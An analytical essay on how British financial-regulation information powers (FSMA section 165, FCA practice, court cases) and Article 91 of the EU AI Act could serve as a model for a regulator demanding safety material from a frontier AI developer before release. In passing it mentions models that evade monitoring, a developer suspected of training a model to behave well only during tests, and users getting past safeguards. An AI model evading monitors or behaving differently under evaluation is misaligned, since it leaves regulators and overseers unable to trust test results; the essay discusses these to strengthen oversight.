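Nearly every subject that a sensible regulator might ask about would be connected to the broad function. The limits on breadth and burden would still prevent the regulator from demanding every email D had ever sent. But these limits mainly restrict how much the regulator can ask for, so D would have little protection against questions about any part of its business.

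Functions under FSMA are also broad. Financial firms cope with that breadth, but they know from long experience what the regulators usually ask for, and D would not.

A narrow list of risks could leave the regulator without the power to demand material about a new one. Drafters a few years ago might have named hacking and biological weapons but left out models that evade monitoring, which now worry evaluators a good deal. It would probably be better to give the regulator a fairly general function and require each notice to name the risk or decision for which it needs the material. Parliament would not have to predict the risks, and D would still know what purpose the request had to serve.

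### Article 91 of the EU's AI Act

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act is already a rule of this kind. It lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act makes it keep, and for additional information "necessary" to assess its compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Section 165 does not require the regulators to give a purpose.

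The EU also has a more definite standard for judging requests, because the Act imposes duties on providers and the Commission asks questions to find out whether they are meeting them. A request for D's hacking tests would be easy to justify, because providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A request about D's next training run would have to relate to one of the duties. Britain has no such duties, so a British statute would need to create some to copy this approach.

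Article 91 has a counterpart to the PRA's ground for collecting material on behalf of the Bank. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises on general-purpose models, can ask the Commission to request information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which the Act lists. AISI could have the same arrangement with a British regulator once a statute listed AISI's tasks.

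The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026. It does not have to announce its requests, so outsiders may not learn whether it has sent any. It is still uncertain how strictly the Commission or the courts will read "necessary". On its face the word is stricter than "reasonably required", but judges could read it generously.

An investigator who explains too much about the purpose of a request may forewarn the people under investigation, as the Court of Appeal recognised in an earlier tax case that *Kotton* quotes. If the regulator suspected that D had trained its model to behave well only during tests, it would not want to say so in the notice. It could instead give its purpose as "to assess how reliable D's test results are", which would be accurate and would reveal much less.

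### Two notices to Developer D

Suppose Parliament has given the AI regulator the function of assessing a frontier model's dangers before release, and each notice must state its purpose. Three weeks before D's release, the regulator asks for:

- the results of all tests since 1 September of whether the new model can break into computer networks or help somebody make a biological weapon;
- entries in the incident log since 1 January in which a user got past a safeguard that the new model will also have;
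- a description of the new model's safeguards.

It gives its purpose as deciding whether the model could cause serious harm once the public can use it.

The test results and the description plainly serve that purpose. D would have a stronger objection to the log, because the incidents involved older models. But a safeguard that failed in March may fail again, so the log is rationally connected to the purpose. The request is also limited by date and subject, and D can answer most of it from existing files, so it should pass the test.

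Parliament could avoid even the argument about the log by borrowing a rule from tax law. Taxpayers cannot appeal against a demand for records that the law requires them to keep. If the statute required D to keep an incident log, it could also let the regulator see the log without having to show each time that the log was reasonably required.

Suppose instead that, to understand D's approach to safety, the regulator demands "all documents and messages relating to the safety of D's models" since the company began. Some of these would certainly bear on the new model, but most would not, and D might have to search millions of messages to find the relevant ones. Parker Hannifin's case suggests that the useful documents do not justify demanding the rest, and Eversholt's case suggests that the regulator's ignorance does not justify it either. If the regulator refused to narrow the request, a court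 that followed those cases would probably find it excessive.

The regulator could fix the notice by splitting it in two. The first notice could ask D for a list of the tests it had run on the new model, the committees that would approve the release and the papers those committees had seen. D could probably compile that in a day or two, and the request would be hard to call unreasonable because the regulator could not otherwise know what to ask for. The second notice could then demand papers by name.

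## Deadlines and everyday use

Even a well-drafted notice to Developer D would be of little use if D could answer it after the release. Section 165 lets a regulator set any reasonable deadline and lets an officer demand material at once. In everyday supervision, however, the FCA now tries to give firms eight weeks to answer a one-off data request, whereas D's regulator has three weeks until the release.

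### Two speeds

Under section 165(2) of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a notice sets a deadline and a place for providing information or documents. The deadline must be reasonable, but the Act specifies no number of days. A court would probably weigh the work involved against the regulator's reason for hurrying. Two days might be reasonable for a bank's latest board minutes but not for ten years of customer complaints. The Act does not say the place must be reasonable, so a notice could require documents in London even if the recipient kept them in California. The place matters less now that firms can usually upload documents.

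Subsection 3 allows a faster demand. An officer with the regulator's written authorisation can require material "without delay", which presumably means as soon as the recipient can manage it, so a firm would have time to find a file but not to spend a week deciding whether to hand it over. The authorisation must specify or describe the material, so an officer authorised to demand a broker's client-money records for March could not use that authorisation to demand its emails about a merger.

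The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* has always let the regulator require information either by written notice with a reasonable deadline or through an officer who can demand it without delay. The "reasonably required" test and the list of unlicensed people in subsection 7 apply to both powers. An officer could therefore demand information from developer D today about the service it provides to its insurer client.

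The regulator's agents count as officers, so it can authorise an outside specialist. An AI regulator could send a scientist from AISI, who would be more likely than a lawyer to notice that a test report was missing, though this could also put AISI's early access at risk.

Section 165(3) does not give an FCA officer a right to enter a firm's premises. A separate FCA rule requires licensed firms to let the FCA into their business premises during reasonable hours, with or without notice, but the FCA accepts that the rule does not let it force its way in. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, or a warrant, to enter a developer's premises if it suspected that the developer was about to delete its incident log.

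### The duty to be open

Financial regulators learn a great deal without sending notices. Firms file regular returns and must report certain events. Under the FCA's Principle 11, they also have a standing duty to deal with their regulators "in an open and cooperative way" and to disclose anything about the firm that the FCA would reasonably expect to be told. The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 imposes almost the same duty.

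A bank that discovers a software fault has overcharged 40,000 customers must tell the FCA without being asked. The FCA could not send a section 165 notice about the fault until it had some reason to suspect it.

The duty also applies when the FCA asks a firm for information. The FCA expects the firm to attend meetings, open its records and computer systems, produce documents and answer questions "truthfully, fully and promptly". The firm should take reasonable steps to make sure that its staff, its agents and the rest of its group do the same. A supervisor who wants a committee paper can therefore ask for it by telephone or email. As with exchanges, the FCA reserves its statutory powers for cases where asking does not work.

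A firm that breaches Principle 11 can face discipline but does not commit a crime. A court can treat a firm that ignores a formal notice as if it were in contempt, but it cannot do so for a breach of Principle 11. The FCA says that it would not normally use the informal route to get something it could not obtain under Part XI, so firms generally keep the Act's protections when they cooperate informally.

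#### Suppliers' contracts

An FCA rule extends the duty to some suppliers through their customers. A firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that suppliers under "material outsourcing arrangements" deal openly with the FCA. These are broadly arrangements whose failure would cast serious doubt on the firm's fitness to hold its licence. When the firm signs or renews such a contract, it should make sure the supplier has to cooperate and give the FCA access to its premises. The PRA has a similar rule for many firms and requires the cooperation to be "timely".

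This partly fills the gap that section 165 leaves for banks' suppliers. If a bank ran its fraud checks on D's model, its contract with D might require D to answer the FCA's questions. But D would have to cooperate only on the FCA's functions in relation to that bank, and if D refused, the FCA could discipline only the bank. The FCA normally asks the regulated firm first anyway.

#### A duty for developers

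An AI developer owes no duty of openness to anyone in Britain, but an AI statute could create one. Officials fear that developers' lawyers will advise them to hand over only what the law requires, and the duty would help because the law would then require openness.

The phrase "anything the regulator would reasonably expect notice of" is vague. Banks can interpret it using years of guidance and detailed notification rules, but D would have to guess whether a new regulator expected to hear about a promising but unconfirmed hacking result. A list of examples would make the duty much clearer, and might include the start of a large training run, a serious failure of a safeguard and a decision to release a model.

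Enforcement would also be weaker. A bank that conceals information risks losing the licence its whole business depends on, but D would have no licence to lose. Parliament would have to rely on fines or some power over sales in Britain.

The FCA can also learn about a firm by posing as a customer, which it calls mystery shopping. An AI regulator could do the same with a model already on sale by opening an account and trying to get past the safeguards. It could not do that with D's new model until D released it.

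### Compulsion in investigations

The FCA takes the opposite approach once it opens an investigation. It rewrote its guidance on investigations in June 2025, and its *Conduct of typical enforcement investigations* (2025) makes using compulsory powers standard practice, for reasons of fairness, transparency and efficiency.

Compulsion can be fair and helpful to the person who receives the demand. A notice sets out what the recipient has to hand over, and gives it an answer to a client who complains that it has revealed confidential information. An AI developer with strict confidentiality contracts might prefer a notice for the same reason. The FCA usually asks people with no professional connection to the financial industry, such as victims of fraud, to provide information voluntarily instead.

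In a complex investigation, if there is time, the FCA may send a draft request first. The recipient usually has no more than three business days to comment on whether it can meet the proposed deadline. The FCA then confirms or amends the request, after which it will not usually grant an extension without compelling reasons. These arrangements apply whether or not the person under investigation holds a licence, according to the FCA's *Enforcement Guide* (2025). The FCA's *Enforcement Guide (Amendment) Instrument 2026* (2026) changed other parts of the guidance in July but not these arrangements.

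A draft would be well worth three days in D's case. The regulator might ask for "the incident log" without knowing that D keeps one database for security breaches and another for harmful answers. D's engineers could point that out in an afternoon, but the regulator might lose a week if it found out only when the wrong database arrived.

*Information use* (2014) also sets out the PRA's order of preference for gathering information about financial stability. The PRA looks first to firms' regular reports, other authorities and its ordinary powers, including section 165. It uses its special financial stability power for information those sources cannot supply. An AI regulator could similarly check what AISI already holds and what the developer has published before sending a notice.

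### One question for a thousand firms

The regulators can also use section 165 to ask a whole industry the same questions. On 6 February 2024 the FCA began a survey of bullying, sexual harassment, discrimination and similar behaviour, which it calls non-financial misconduct. The FCA's *Notice to provide information* (2024) for insurance firms cites section 165(1) and sets a deadline of 5 March, four weeks after the survey began.

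The survey went to 1,028 wholesale firms (firms that deal mainly with other businesses), made up of banks, brokers, and London market insurers and insurance intermediaries. Each had to state how many incidents it had recorded in 2021, 2022 and 2023, sorted by type, how the firm had detected them and what happened afterwards, and to count incidents involving senior managers separately. The survey also covered confidentiality agreements, whistleblowing policies and what information reached the board. The FCA told firms not to name anyone.

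The FCA explained in the letter why a financial regulator wanted this information, although section 165 did not require it to. It argued that a culture of ignoring allegations is a regulatory concern. It also accepted that some firms would have to search their personnel files by hand, and told any firm that could not finish in time to say so immediately. Firms received a copy of the questions so they could collect their answers before filling in the online form, and companies in the same group could send one return.

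The FCA's *Culture and non-financial misconduct survey* reports that 984 firms responded, 96% of those surveyed, including all 181 wholesale banks. The number of reported incidents rose over the three years covered. Bullying and harassment made up 26% of incidents and discrimination 23%. Firms took disciplinary or other action in 43% of cases. 38% of firms said their board received no information on non-financial misconduct. The FCA published results for each sector but not for individual firms.

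With a compulsory power and a four-week deadline, the FCA got almost every firm to answer, but the answers were not easy to compare. The largest category, at 41%, was "other", which firms had used for drunkenness, data breaches, misuse of expenses and even poor performance. The FCA also warned that a high number of complaints might show that staff felt able to speak up, while a low number might show the opposite.

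An AI regulator that asked every frontier developer for its "safety incidents" would have the same problem. One developer might count every time a user got past a safeguard, while another might count only the cases that caused harm. The developer with the best monitoring might also report the most incidents. Because there are few frontier developers, the regulator could agree definitions with all of them before it sent the first notice, which would have been impractical for the FCA with 1,028 firms.

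The FCA's later *Information on financial advice data request survey* (2025) shows how a request could spare small companies some questions. In mid-2025 the FCA sent financial advisers an online form with follow-up questions that many small firms would never see. A similar form would suit an AI laboratory with a few dozen staff. Morrey and Charles, in *FCA's section 165 request signals strategic shift*, regard a section 165 request to advice and wealth management firms as a sign that the FCA is moving towards market-wide supervision based on data. They work for Grant Thornton, which advises firms on such matters, so they have some interest in presenting it as a turning point.

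### How many requests, and how long

The FCA made 664,881 requests for data in 2025/26, an average of 15.8 for each firm, according to its *DC-M01*. Nearly all were for scheduled returns, and fewer than 3% (under 20,000) were one-off ("ad hoc") requests. The total includes both voluntary and compulsory requests, so it does not show how many section 165 notices the FCA sent.

The FCA has been trying to ask firms for less data. The total it asks for fell by 11.2% in a year, according to *Theme 3*, its page of performance figures on data collection, largely because it scrapped some forms. It also stopped requiring 36,000 firms to file a return just to confirm that they had no disciplinary action to report. The PRA is reviewing what it collects from banks, and concedes in *Future banking data* (2026) that producing the data can be costly.

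Firms had complained that one-off requests disrupted their work, so in December 2024 the FCA adopted a policy of allowing eight weeks for a response where possible. In 2025/26, 85% of the one-off requests approved by its internal governance board gave firms at least that long, up from 27% the year before. The average time allowed rose from 42 days to 58. Among the firms the FCA supervises most closely, the share that agreed they had enough time to answer data requests rose from about 30% to 49%.

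These periods would not suit a frontier release. If the regulator sent D a notice exactly three weeks before release, the usual timetables would work out as follows:

| Timetable | Time to answer | When D's answer would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Average one-off FCA request, 2025/26 | 58 days | 37 days after release |
| 2024 misconduct survey | 28 days | 7 days after release |
| Average monthly return, 2025/26 | 20 days | 1 day before release |

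The comparison is a little unfair to the FCA. Most of its one-off requests are for learning about a market, not for making a decision by a certain date, and it can set a deadline of days when something is urgent. But D's lawyers would quote the eight-week policy as evidence of what British regulators consider reasonable, so an AI statute should state that a planned release is a reason to set a shorter deadline.

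The 20-day figure for monthly returns is the most useful one in the table for an AI regulator. Firms can complete these returns that quickly because they know the questions in advance and have built systems to answer them.

### Three kinds of deadline

A fixed period would be the simplest option. Parliament could give every recipient 28 days, and nobody would argue about what was reasonable. But a developer could then release its model on day 21 and answer a week later without breaking the law. A fixed period of ten days would leave the regulator 11 days to read the answers before that release, but it would also apply to requests that needed a month. Parliament would soon have to add exceptions, and people would argue about those instead.

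**A deadline that depends on the release** would deal with this. The statute could require D to answer at least ten days before the model went on sale. A slow answer would then delay D's own release, giving D a strong reason to be quick.

The drawback is that an information power would begin to control releases, even if the regulator had no right to object to what it read. Reynolds opposes laws meant to slow frontier development, and developers would see this as one. Parliament would also have to define a release. D might use the model internally for two months, offer it to a few customers, then open it to the public and update it every few weeks. Covering every update would be unworkable, but if the rule applied only to the public launch, it would miss the internal use that worries Apollo Research.

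A developer could still be running tests on the day it answered a request for information. The statute would have to require it to send any later result that significantly changed its answer. Otherwise, it could answer promptly, finish the most worrying test the following week, and not have to disclose the result.

**An immediate demand** would give the regulator whatever records existed at that moment, before anyone could edit them. It would suit a log or a finished report, and would be the best choice if the regulator feared that D was deleting records. It would work badly for explanations, because an engineer who had to account for a strange test score within hours might get it wrong, and D's lawyers would tell everybody to write as little as possible.

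Using this power before every release would also treat cooperative developers as suspects. The FCA says it rarely seeks access to firms' premises without notice, but the possibility still encourages firms to keep their records in order.

A deadline tied to the release is the only one of the three that ensures the regulator gets the information while it can still matter. But it also needs a legal duty not to release early. Otherwise, if a section 165-style notice set a deadline ten days before the planned launch, D could bring the launch forward.

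#### Rushed answers

Short deadlines can produce unusable answers. D might send 40,000 unsorted files on the last afternoon, or a neat summary that turns out to be wrong. Either would leave the regulator worse off than a smaller request would have, because its staff would spend the remaining days working out what they had received.

The regulator would do better to set a separate deadline for each item. Section 165 allows this, since the notice specifies the period for responding and the regulator can send as many notices as it reasonably needs.

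### What D could send in days

D already has much of what the regulator wants, because it needs the same material to decide whether to release the model. The deadlines below are estimates for a large, well-organised developer:

| Material | Plausible deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finished test reports and recorded scores | 2 working days | D has them on file |
| Papers for the committee that approves the release | 2 working days | D has them on file |
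| Incident log | 2 working days | D only has to export it, though removing customers' details could take longer |
| Description of the safeguards, with a senior signature | 1 week | Engineers' notes exist, but someone must write and check a version for outsiders |
| Incidents in the regulator's own categories | 1 to 2 weeks | Staff must reclassify each entry |
| Messages about a particular failure | 3 weeks or more | D must search, and lawyers must sift the results |

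If D sells in the EU, it could also send a copy of its EU technical documentation the same day.

Suppose the regulator sends D a draft notice on a Monday, exactly three weeks before the release. D comments by Thursday, and the regulator issues the final version on Friday. The test reports, committee papers and log arrive the following Tuesday, and the signed description three days later. The regulator then has ten days to read it all and ask about anything that looks odd. It would have to leave the messages for later, or ask only for those about one incident.

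That timetable works only if nothing goes wrong. D might misread a question, or the one person who understands the biological tests might be on holiday. It would be safer for the regulator to settle the standard questions months earlier, as the FCA does with its monthly returns. D could fill in the answers as it finished each test, and the regulator could use the last three weeks to send notices about anything the answers left unexplained.

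## Challenge and refusal: the courts and enforcement

The timetable for Developer D works only if D answers the notice. D might instead ask a court to set the notice aside, or refuse to answer. FSMA provides no appeal against a section 165 notice, so D would have to use judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. If D refused, an AI regulator with a copy of FSMA's powers could ask the High Court to punish D and its directors as though they were in contempt of court, but the regulator would not have the quicker punishments that the FCA can use on licensed firms.

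### Asking a court to set a notice aside

On an appeal, a tribunal could decide for itself whether the regulator needed the documents. A judge hearing a judicial review asks the narrower questions of whether the Act allowed the regulator to send this notice to this person and whether a reasonable regulator could have made that decision. If the notice intrudes on privacy, the judge may also ask whether the intrusion is proportionate under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

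The recipient needs the court's permission to bring the case and must apply promptly, within three months at most. Applying does not suspend the notice, so a recipient that wants to wait for the judgment before answering must ask for an interim order.

A developer would have a fair chance of overturning a demand that fell outside the regulator's functions. It would probably lose if it complained that the regulator had asked for twelve test reports when four would have been enough, because courts usually leave that kind of choice to the regulator.

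Courts are reluctant to interfere with an expert regulator's judgement in its own field, as Mondaq's *High Court upholds FCA decision to announce investigation and name relevant firm* (2026) explains. In a recent case, the FCA had planned to announce an investigation without naming the firm involved, then decided to name it and gave it 24 hours' notice. The firm sued, arguing mainly that the FCA had misread its own guidance. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *High Court dismisses challenge to FCA's decision to name firm*. A new AI regulator might get less deference at first, unless it could show that people who understood the models had drafted its notices.

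Challenges to other public bodies' notices have also failed. The High Court dismissed a claim against tax notices to third parties, and held that missing, late or inadequate reasons had not made them invalid (Counsel's *Derrin Brother Properties Ltd v Revenue and Customs Commissioners*). In 2023 the government went to court to avoid giving the Covid-19 Inquiry unredacted WhatsApp messages, and lost. It had argued that the inquiry's chair could not compel it to hand over irrelevant material, according to the law firm Burness Paull.

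No court appears to have given a substantive judgment on section 165 itself. Judges have mentioned it in passing in cases about investigators the regulators appoint under neighbouring sections. Two of those cases, *Amro* and *Neville Registrars*, come closest to showing how a court would handle a dispute over a section 165 notice.

### The American request in *Amro*

The Court of Appeal's 2010 decision in *Financial Services Authority (FSA) & Ors v Amro International SA & Ors* arose from a New York lawsuit in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Andreas Badian and others had driven down the share price of Sedona, an American company, in 2001. Badian worked for an investment adviser whose clients included Amro. Amro had lent Sedona $2.5 million and could convert the debt into shares on certain dates, so the lower the price fell, the more shares it could get.

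The SEC believed that Goodman Jones, a London accountancy firm, had kept the books of Amro, a similar company called Creon and a long list of related companies. On 24 July 2009 it asked the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, to get every document relating to these companies since 2000. The SEC had until the end of August to gather evidence.

FSA staff telephoned on the Monday. They did not understand why the SEC needed papers about Creon and the related companies, which its published complaint did not mention, or why the request covered so many years. The SEC replied that Creon seemed to have taken part in the same kind of trading, and that American law allowed it to prove a pattern of behaviour.

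The FSA asked Goodman Jones for the papers voluntarily. The accountants declined because they owed their clients confidentiality, but said it would help if the FSA used its powers to compel disclosure. They also said they held some of the records and could supply them in time.

Section 169 of FSMA lets the British regulator help a foreign one either by using section 165 or by appointing investigators. The FSA could not use section 165 on Goodman Jones, an accountancy firm with no financial licence, so it appointed two of its staff as investigators. They sent their notice on 4 August. The firm queried one vague phrase, "persons affiliated with them", and the FSA replaced it with the names of Badian, his brother and their father.

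Amro and Creon applied for judicial review on 17 August. Eleven days later Mr Justice Collins quashed the investigators' appointment and their notices. He thought the FSA should not have helped the SEC get more than the papers about the Sedona trading that the SEC had alleged. Amro undertook to have the accountants produce those papers.

#### What the Court of Appeal held

The FSA won its appeal in February 2010. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton, with whom the other two judges agreed, found that Collins had set the standard of relevance too high. Collins had applied the "necessary or expedient" test from section 172, but a demand for documents has to meet only the relevance test in section 171, which Stanley Burnton called "a relatively low hurdle".

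The confidentiality of the papers did not lead him to apply a stricter test, because papers about financial dealings are usually confidential and Parliament had protected them elsewhere in the Act. Proportionality did not help Amro either, because he thought that requirement "easily satisfied" where documents bear on suspected financial malpractice or crime.

He held that Collins had judged the breadth of the request as if it were disclosure in a lawsuit, where the claims already made limit what each side must hand over. Investigators often start before anyone can make a specific allegation, so they need to look more widely. The FSA also did not have to check whether the SEC's reasons were good under American law.

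Amro and Creon argued that the notice was too vague to describe any documents properly. They relied on a case about witness summonses, which must identify documents closely. Stanley Burnton held that investigators can ask for a whole class of documents, such as "all your bank statements for 1984". The recipient must be able to tell which documents to produce, because it may face punishment for leaving some out. Goodman Jones had said within a day that it held some of the records, so it evidently understood the request.

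These rulings concerned sections 169 to 172. The ruling on description would probably also apply to section 165, which uses the same wording. D could therefore not object to a demand for every hacking report since January, but it could object to one for "anything else of concern", because its staff could not know what to collect. The ruling on relevance would apply less readily, because section 165's "reasonably required" test does not depend on the regulator's opinion.

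#### What the delay cost

The FSA won, but the SEC's August deadline had passed while the notices were still quashed. By the time of the appeal the SEC needed the papers less urgently, and Stanley Burnton thought the British litigation might be the reason.

D could use the same delay. If it persuaded a judge to suspend a notice three weeks before the release, it could launch the model and lose the case months later. An AI statute could make a developer lodge the disputed documents with the court when it sued, so that the regulator could read them on the day it won. That would not help if the judgment came after the release, so the courts would also need to hear such cases within days, as Collins did.

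### Neville Registrars and the bill for £1,840

In April 2018 the FCA's investigators demanded information from Neville Registrars Ltd, which keeps lists of shareholders for companies, for an inquiry into someone else. They replaced the demand with another in October. In March 2019 the FCA certified to the High Court that Neville had failed to comply. The two sides then settled everything except who should pay the FCA's costs of £1,840.

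Neville argued that the wrong person had signed the certificate. Section 177 lets "the person imposing the requirement" certify a failure, which Neville took to mean the investigator who had sent the demand. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Neville Registrars Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Morgan of the High Court held that the FCA could certify because the investigator had acted on its behalf. He did not decide whether an investigator could also certify. He complained that the FCA had given him no help on the point, so he had to do his own research.

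Neville mainly objected to having to find and supply the information at its own expense. Morgan held that the Act does not require the FCA to pay, so under an AI law modelled on it D would probably have to pay for its own searches. Neville also relied on the proportionality principle in section 3B, but Morgan was not satisfied that the burden was disproportionate. He did not discuss whether the principle applies to individual demands, so another firm could raise it but could not cite the case to show that it applies.

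### What can follow a refusal

| Consequence | Who decides | Possible without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Public censure or a fine | The regulator | Not normally |
| Loss of permission to do business | The regulator, though the firm can go to the Upper Tribunal | No |
| Treatment as if in contempt of court | The High Court | Yes |
| Prosecution for a false answer | The criminal courts | Yes |
| A search after a failure to comply | A magistrate | Yes |
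| A search before any demand | A magistrate | Only if there are grounds to believe somebody has committed a serious offence |

#### Contempt

Under section 177 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulator can certify to the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session) that somebody has failed to comply with a notice. Refusing to comply is not itself a crime, but if the court finds that the person had no "reasonable excuse", it can deal with them as if they were in contempt, which can mean a fine or up to two years in prison. If the recipient is a company, the court can deal with any director or other officer in the same way.

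The Act does not define a reasonable excuse. A company would presumably have one if the document never existed or the notice never arrived. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2021), who reviews complaints against the regulators, criticised the FCA over a firm that had received a section 165 notice "out of the blue". The firm had given the FCA its address in 2016 and could reasonably have expected the FCA to use it. After *Neville*, the cost of answering seems unlikely to be an excuse.

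Morgan found only one earlier case under section 177. In 2003 the FSA was investigating a Mr Westcott for allegedly selling funeral plans around Durham without a licence. He did not cooperate or attend the hearing. MPA, a mortgage trade publication, reported that the High Court treated him as if he were in contempt because he was frustrating the FSA's statutory duties and harming the public it was there to protect.

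Nobody appears to have been jailed for ignoring a section 165 notice, though people have been jailed for disobeying court orders that the regulators had won. A court jailed John Rourke, an unlicensed deposit-taker in Lancashire, for 20 days for continuing to take deposits after a ruling against him in April 2001 (Professional Adviser, *FSA warns consumers avoid unauthorised operators*). Another man got four months for breaching an order that protected his assets during an FCA investigation (Financial Planning Today, *Individual jailed for failing to co-operate with FCA*).

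#### False answers and missing documents

It is an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years, to answer a demand under Part XI by knowingly or recklessly giving a regulator information that is false or misleading in an important respect. The offence applies to anyone who receives a demand, so D's staff could commit it if an AI statute copied the section. D would then be safer refusing to hand over its incident log than sending a falsified one.

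Destroying documents is also an offence with the same maximum, but only if the person knows or suspects that an investigation under Part XI is under way or likely. A routine question from a supervisor is not an investigation, so if D deleted its incident log after an ordinary notice, its lawyers could argue that nobody there had suspected an investigation. An AI statute should make it an offence to destroy anything requested in a notice.

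The FCA's first prosecution under this provision failed. It alleged that Konstantin Vishnyak, whom it was investigating for insider dealing, had deleted WhatsApp from his phone after being told to hand the phone over (FCA's *Konstantin Vishnyak appears at court for destruction of documents offence* (2019)). He admitted deleting it but said he had wanted to hide his friendship with one of Britain's most wanted men (Bloomberg's *Banker Walks Free From Insider Trading Charge After Deleting WhatsApp*). The jury acquitted him in 2020. The Act provides a defence for people who show they did not mean to conceal the facts in the documents from the investigator, and an AI developer's employee could offer many innocent reasons for deleting old messages.

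The FCA had more success with Jean-Noel Alba, who co-founded the asset manager H2O and oversaw its compliance. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell*, after the FCA asked for records, he oversaw the writing of minutes for meetings, many of which had never happened. He also passed off new due diligence reports as old ones. In July 2025 the FCA fined him £1,049,500 and banned him from regulated financial work. It had read the senior managers' WhatsApp group and asked for original files, whose metadata can show when they were created.

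An AI regulator should ask for original files too, since a developer under pressure might write up a safety review after the event. But it would find the punishment harder to copy. The FCA could act against Alba without a criminal trial because he held a role that needed its approval, and D's head of safety holds no such role.

#### Losing the licence

Amin Patel & Shah, a London firm, had held a licence since 2004 for business that included insurance distribution. On 2 April 2024 the FCA sent it a section 165 notice about its professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients' claims if the firm makes a mistake. The firm says it sent everything the FCA had asked for. The FCA replied that the papers gave too little detail about the policy's exclusions, and that the firm had not answered a question about its agreements with its representatives.

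The firm had also failed to file regular returns covering about three years. The FCA cancelled its permission on 4 December 2025, finding that the firm had not been open and cooperative and was no longer "fit and proper" (*Final Notice*, 2025). An FCA staff member made the decision. The firm could have referred the case to the Upper Tribunal but did not, so no judge considered it.

The condition the firm failed covers how a firm responds to the FCA's requests for information as well as to its formal demands. A licensed firm can therefore put its business at risk by being uncooperative over an emailed request. But the FCA took 20 months to cancel the permission, so this power would not get an answer from anyone within three weeks.

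#### Search warrants

Section 176, *Entry of premises under warrant* (2014), lets the regulator seek a warrant against anyone who has ignored a demand, if the documents are on the premises. The regulator can also seek a warrant before making a demand, if it expects the recipient to ignore the demand or destroy the papers. That warrant can cover only the premises of an authorised person or of an appointed representative, who does business under a licensed firm's responsibility, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed one of certain serious offences.

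If an AI statute copied this wording, the regulator could search D's London office after D had ignored a notice. It could not search first to stop D from deleting its log, although that is when a warrant would be most useful. To allow the earlier search, Parliament would need to replace "authorised person" with "covered developer".

The police carry out the search, and FCA investigators can take part under a constable's supervision, as the FCA's *ENFG App 1.7 Search and seizure powers* (2025) explains. The police can use reasonable force, and can require anyone there to explain a document or say where it is. It is less clear what they could take if D's London staff worked on files stored in California, because the section refers to documents and information on the premises.

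An AI regulator would also have to be careful with legal advice, which a developer's files are bound to contain. In March 2026 the High Court ruled that a search of a barrister's home in an FCA fraud investigation had been unlawful. FCA staff had started drafting the application under section 176, then moved the wording to a form for an ordinary police warrant (Stephenson Harwood's *FCA’s exercise of criminal powers successfully challenged by judicial review* (2026)). According to Macfarlanes' *FCA search warrant quashed*, this was the wrong procedure because the barrister's devices would inevitably hold privileged legal material, for which the law requires a stricter procedure.

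The judges blamed a lack of rigour, not bad faith, and left the Crown Court to decide whether the police had to return what they had taken. Devereux Chambers' *Akash Nawbatt QC and Sebastian Purnell successfully defend JR challenge* (2017) describes similar reluctance in the High Court, which refused that year to make HMRC destroy work based on answers to an allegedly invalid notice. D would therefore have good reason to challenge a notice before complying, since it might win afterwards and still not get its information back.

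### Would it work without a licence?

Firms rarely challenge section 165 notices, and an obvious explanation is that the regulator controls their licences. If that is the whole explanation, an AI statute that copied Part XI in full could still achieve little, because AI developers have no licence for a regulator to withdraw.

The cases give this argument some support. The FCA shut down Amin Patel & Shah's regulated business without going to court, whereas the FSA had to go to court over Westcott, who allegedly had no licence. A bank also expects to deal with the PRA for decades, so it has little to gain from a dispute over a set of minutes.

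But firms have other reasons not to challenge a notice. After *Amro* they would expect to lose, and answering a notice is usually cheaper than suing. AI developers would have the same reasons. The comparison with tax does not show which explanation matters more, because taxpayers hold no licence from HMRC and often contest its notices, but they also have a right of appeal that financial firms lack.

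Several British information powers apply to people who hold no licence. HMRC can fine a taxpayer who ignores a notice £300, and then up to £60 a day. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examining takeovers demand information from any "person" if the demand is proportionate to how the information will be used. The court quotes that power in *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor*. Another judgment published by the National Archives quotes a letter in which government-appointed investigators warned a man who had missed their meetings that a court could imprison or fine him for contempt.

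The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* itself gives the contempt procedure to two bodies that issue no licences. The ombudsman, who settles customers' complaints, can certify a refusal, and so can the manager of the compensation scheme for customers of failed firms. Parliament evidently thought the threat of contempt was useful even to bodies that do not control licences, although the firms they deal with are usually licensed.

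#### American companies

Most of those examples involve people or companies with a lot to lose in Britain. Two cases involving American companies are a better guide to D. In 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Facebook £50.5 million, almost all of it for deliberately limiting the compliance reports it had to make during its takeover of Giphy. Facebook had a large British business and needed the CMA's decision on the deal.

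In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering information requests made under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British rules could not bind it. 4chan had no British office to search and no obvious British assets to seize.

Neither company held a licence from the body that fined it, but they differed in how much they had in Britain. The licence argument is therefore only partly correct. An AI regulator would lack the FCA's easiest way of getting answers, but the statute would still have force. It would be stronger against a developer with British staff, customers and contracts than against one whose only link to Britain was that people there could download its model.

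D has a subsidiary and several British banks as customers, and those banks do hold licences. If the High Court found D in contempt, the PRA could reasonably ask each bank whether it was wise to rely on D, which might worry D more than the fine.

### D's subsidiary and its American parent

Suppose the AI regulator sends its notice to D's UK subsidiary, which replies that its parent in California holds the test results and the incident log. If that is true, the subsidiary has a strong claim to a reasonable excuse. The court can also punish the subsidiary's directors, including by imprisonment, but they would probably have a strong claim too if they could not open the files themselves and had asked the parent for them and been refused.

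A judge would be less sympathetic to a director of the subsidiary who also helped to run the parent's safety work and could open the log from London. D could avoid the problem by appointing directors with no access to anything sensitive.

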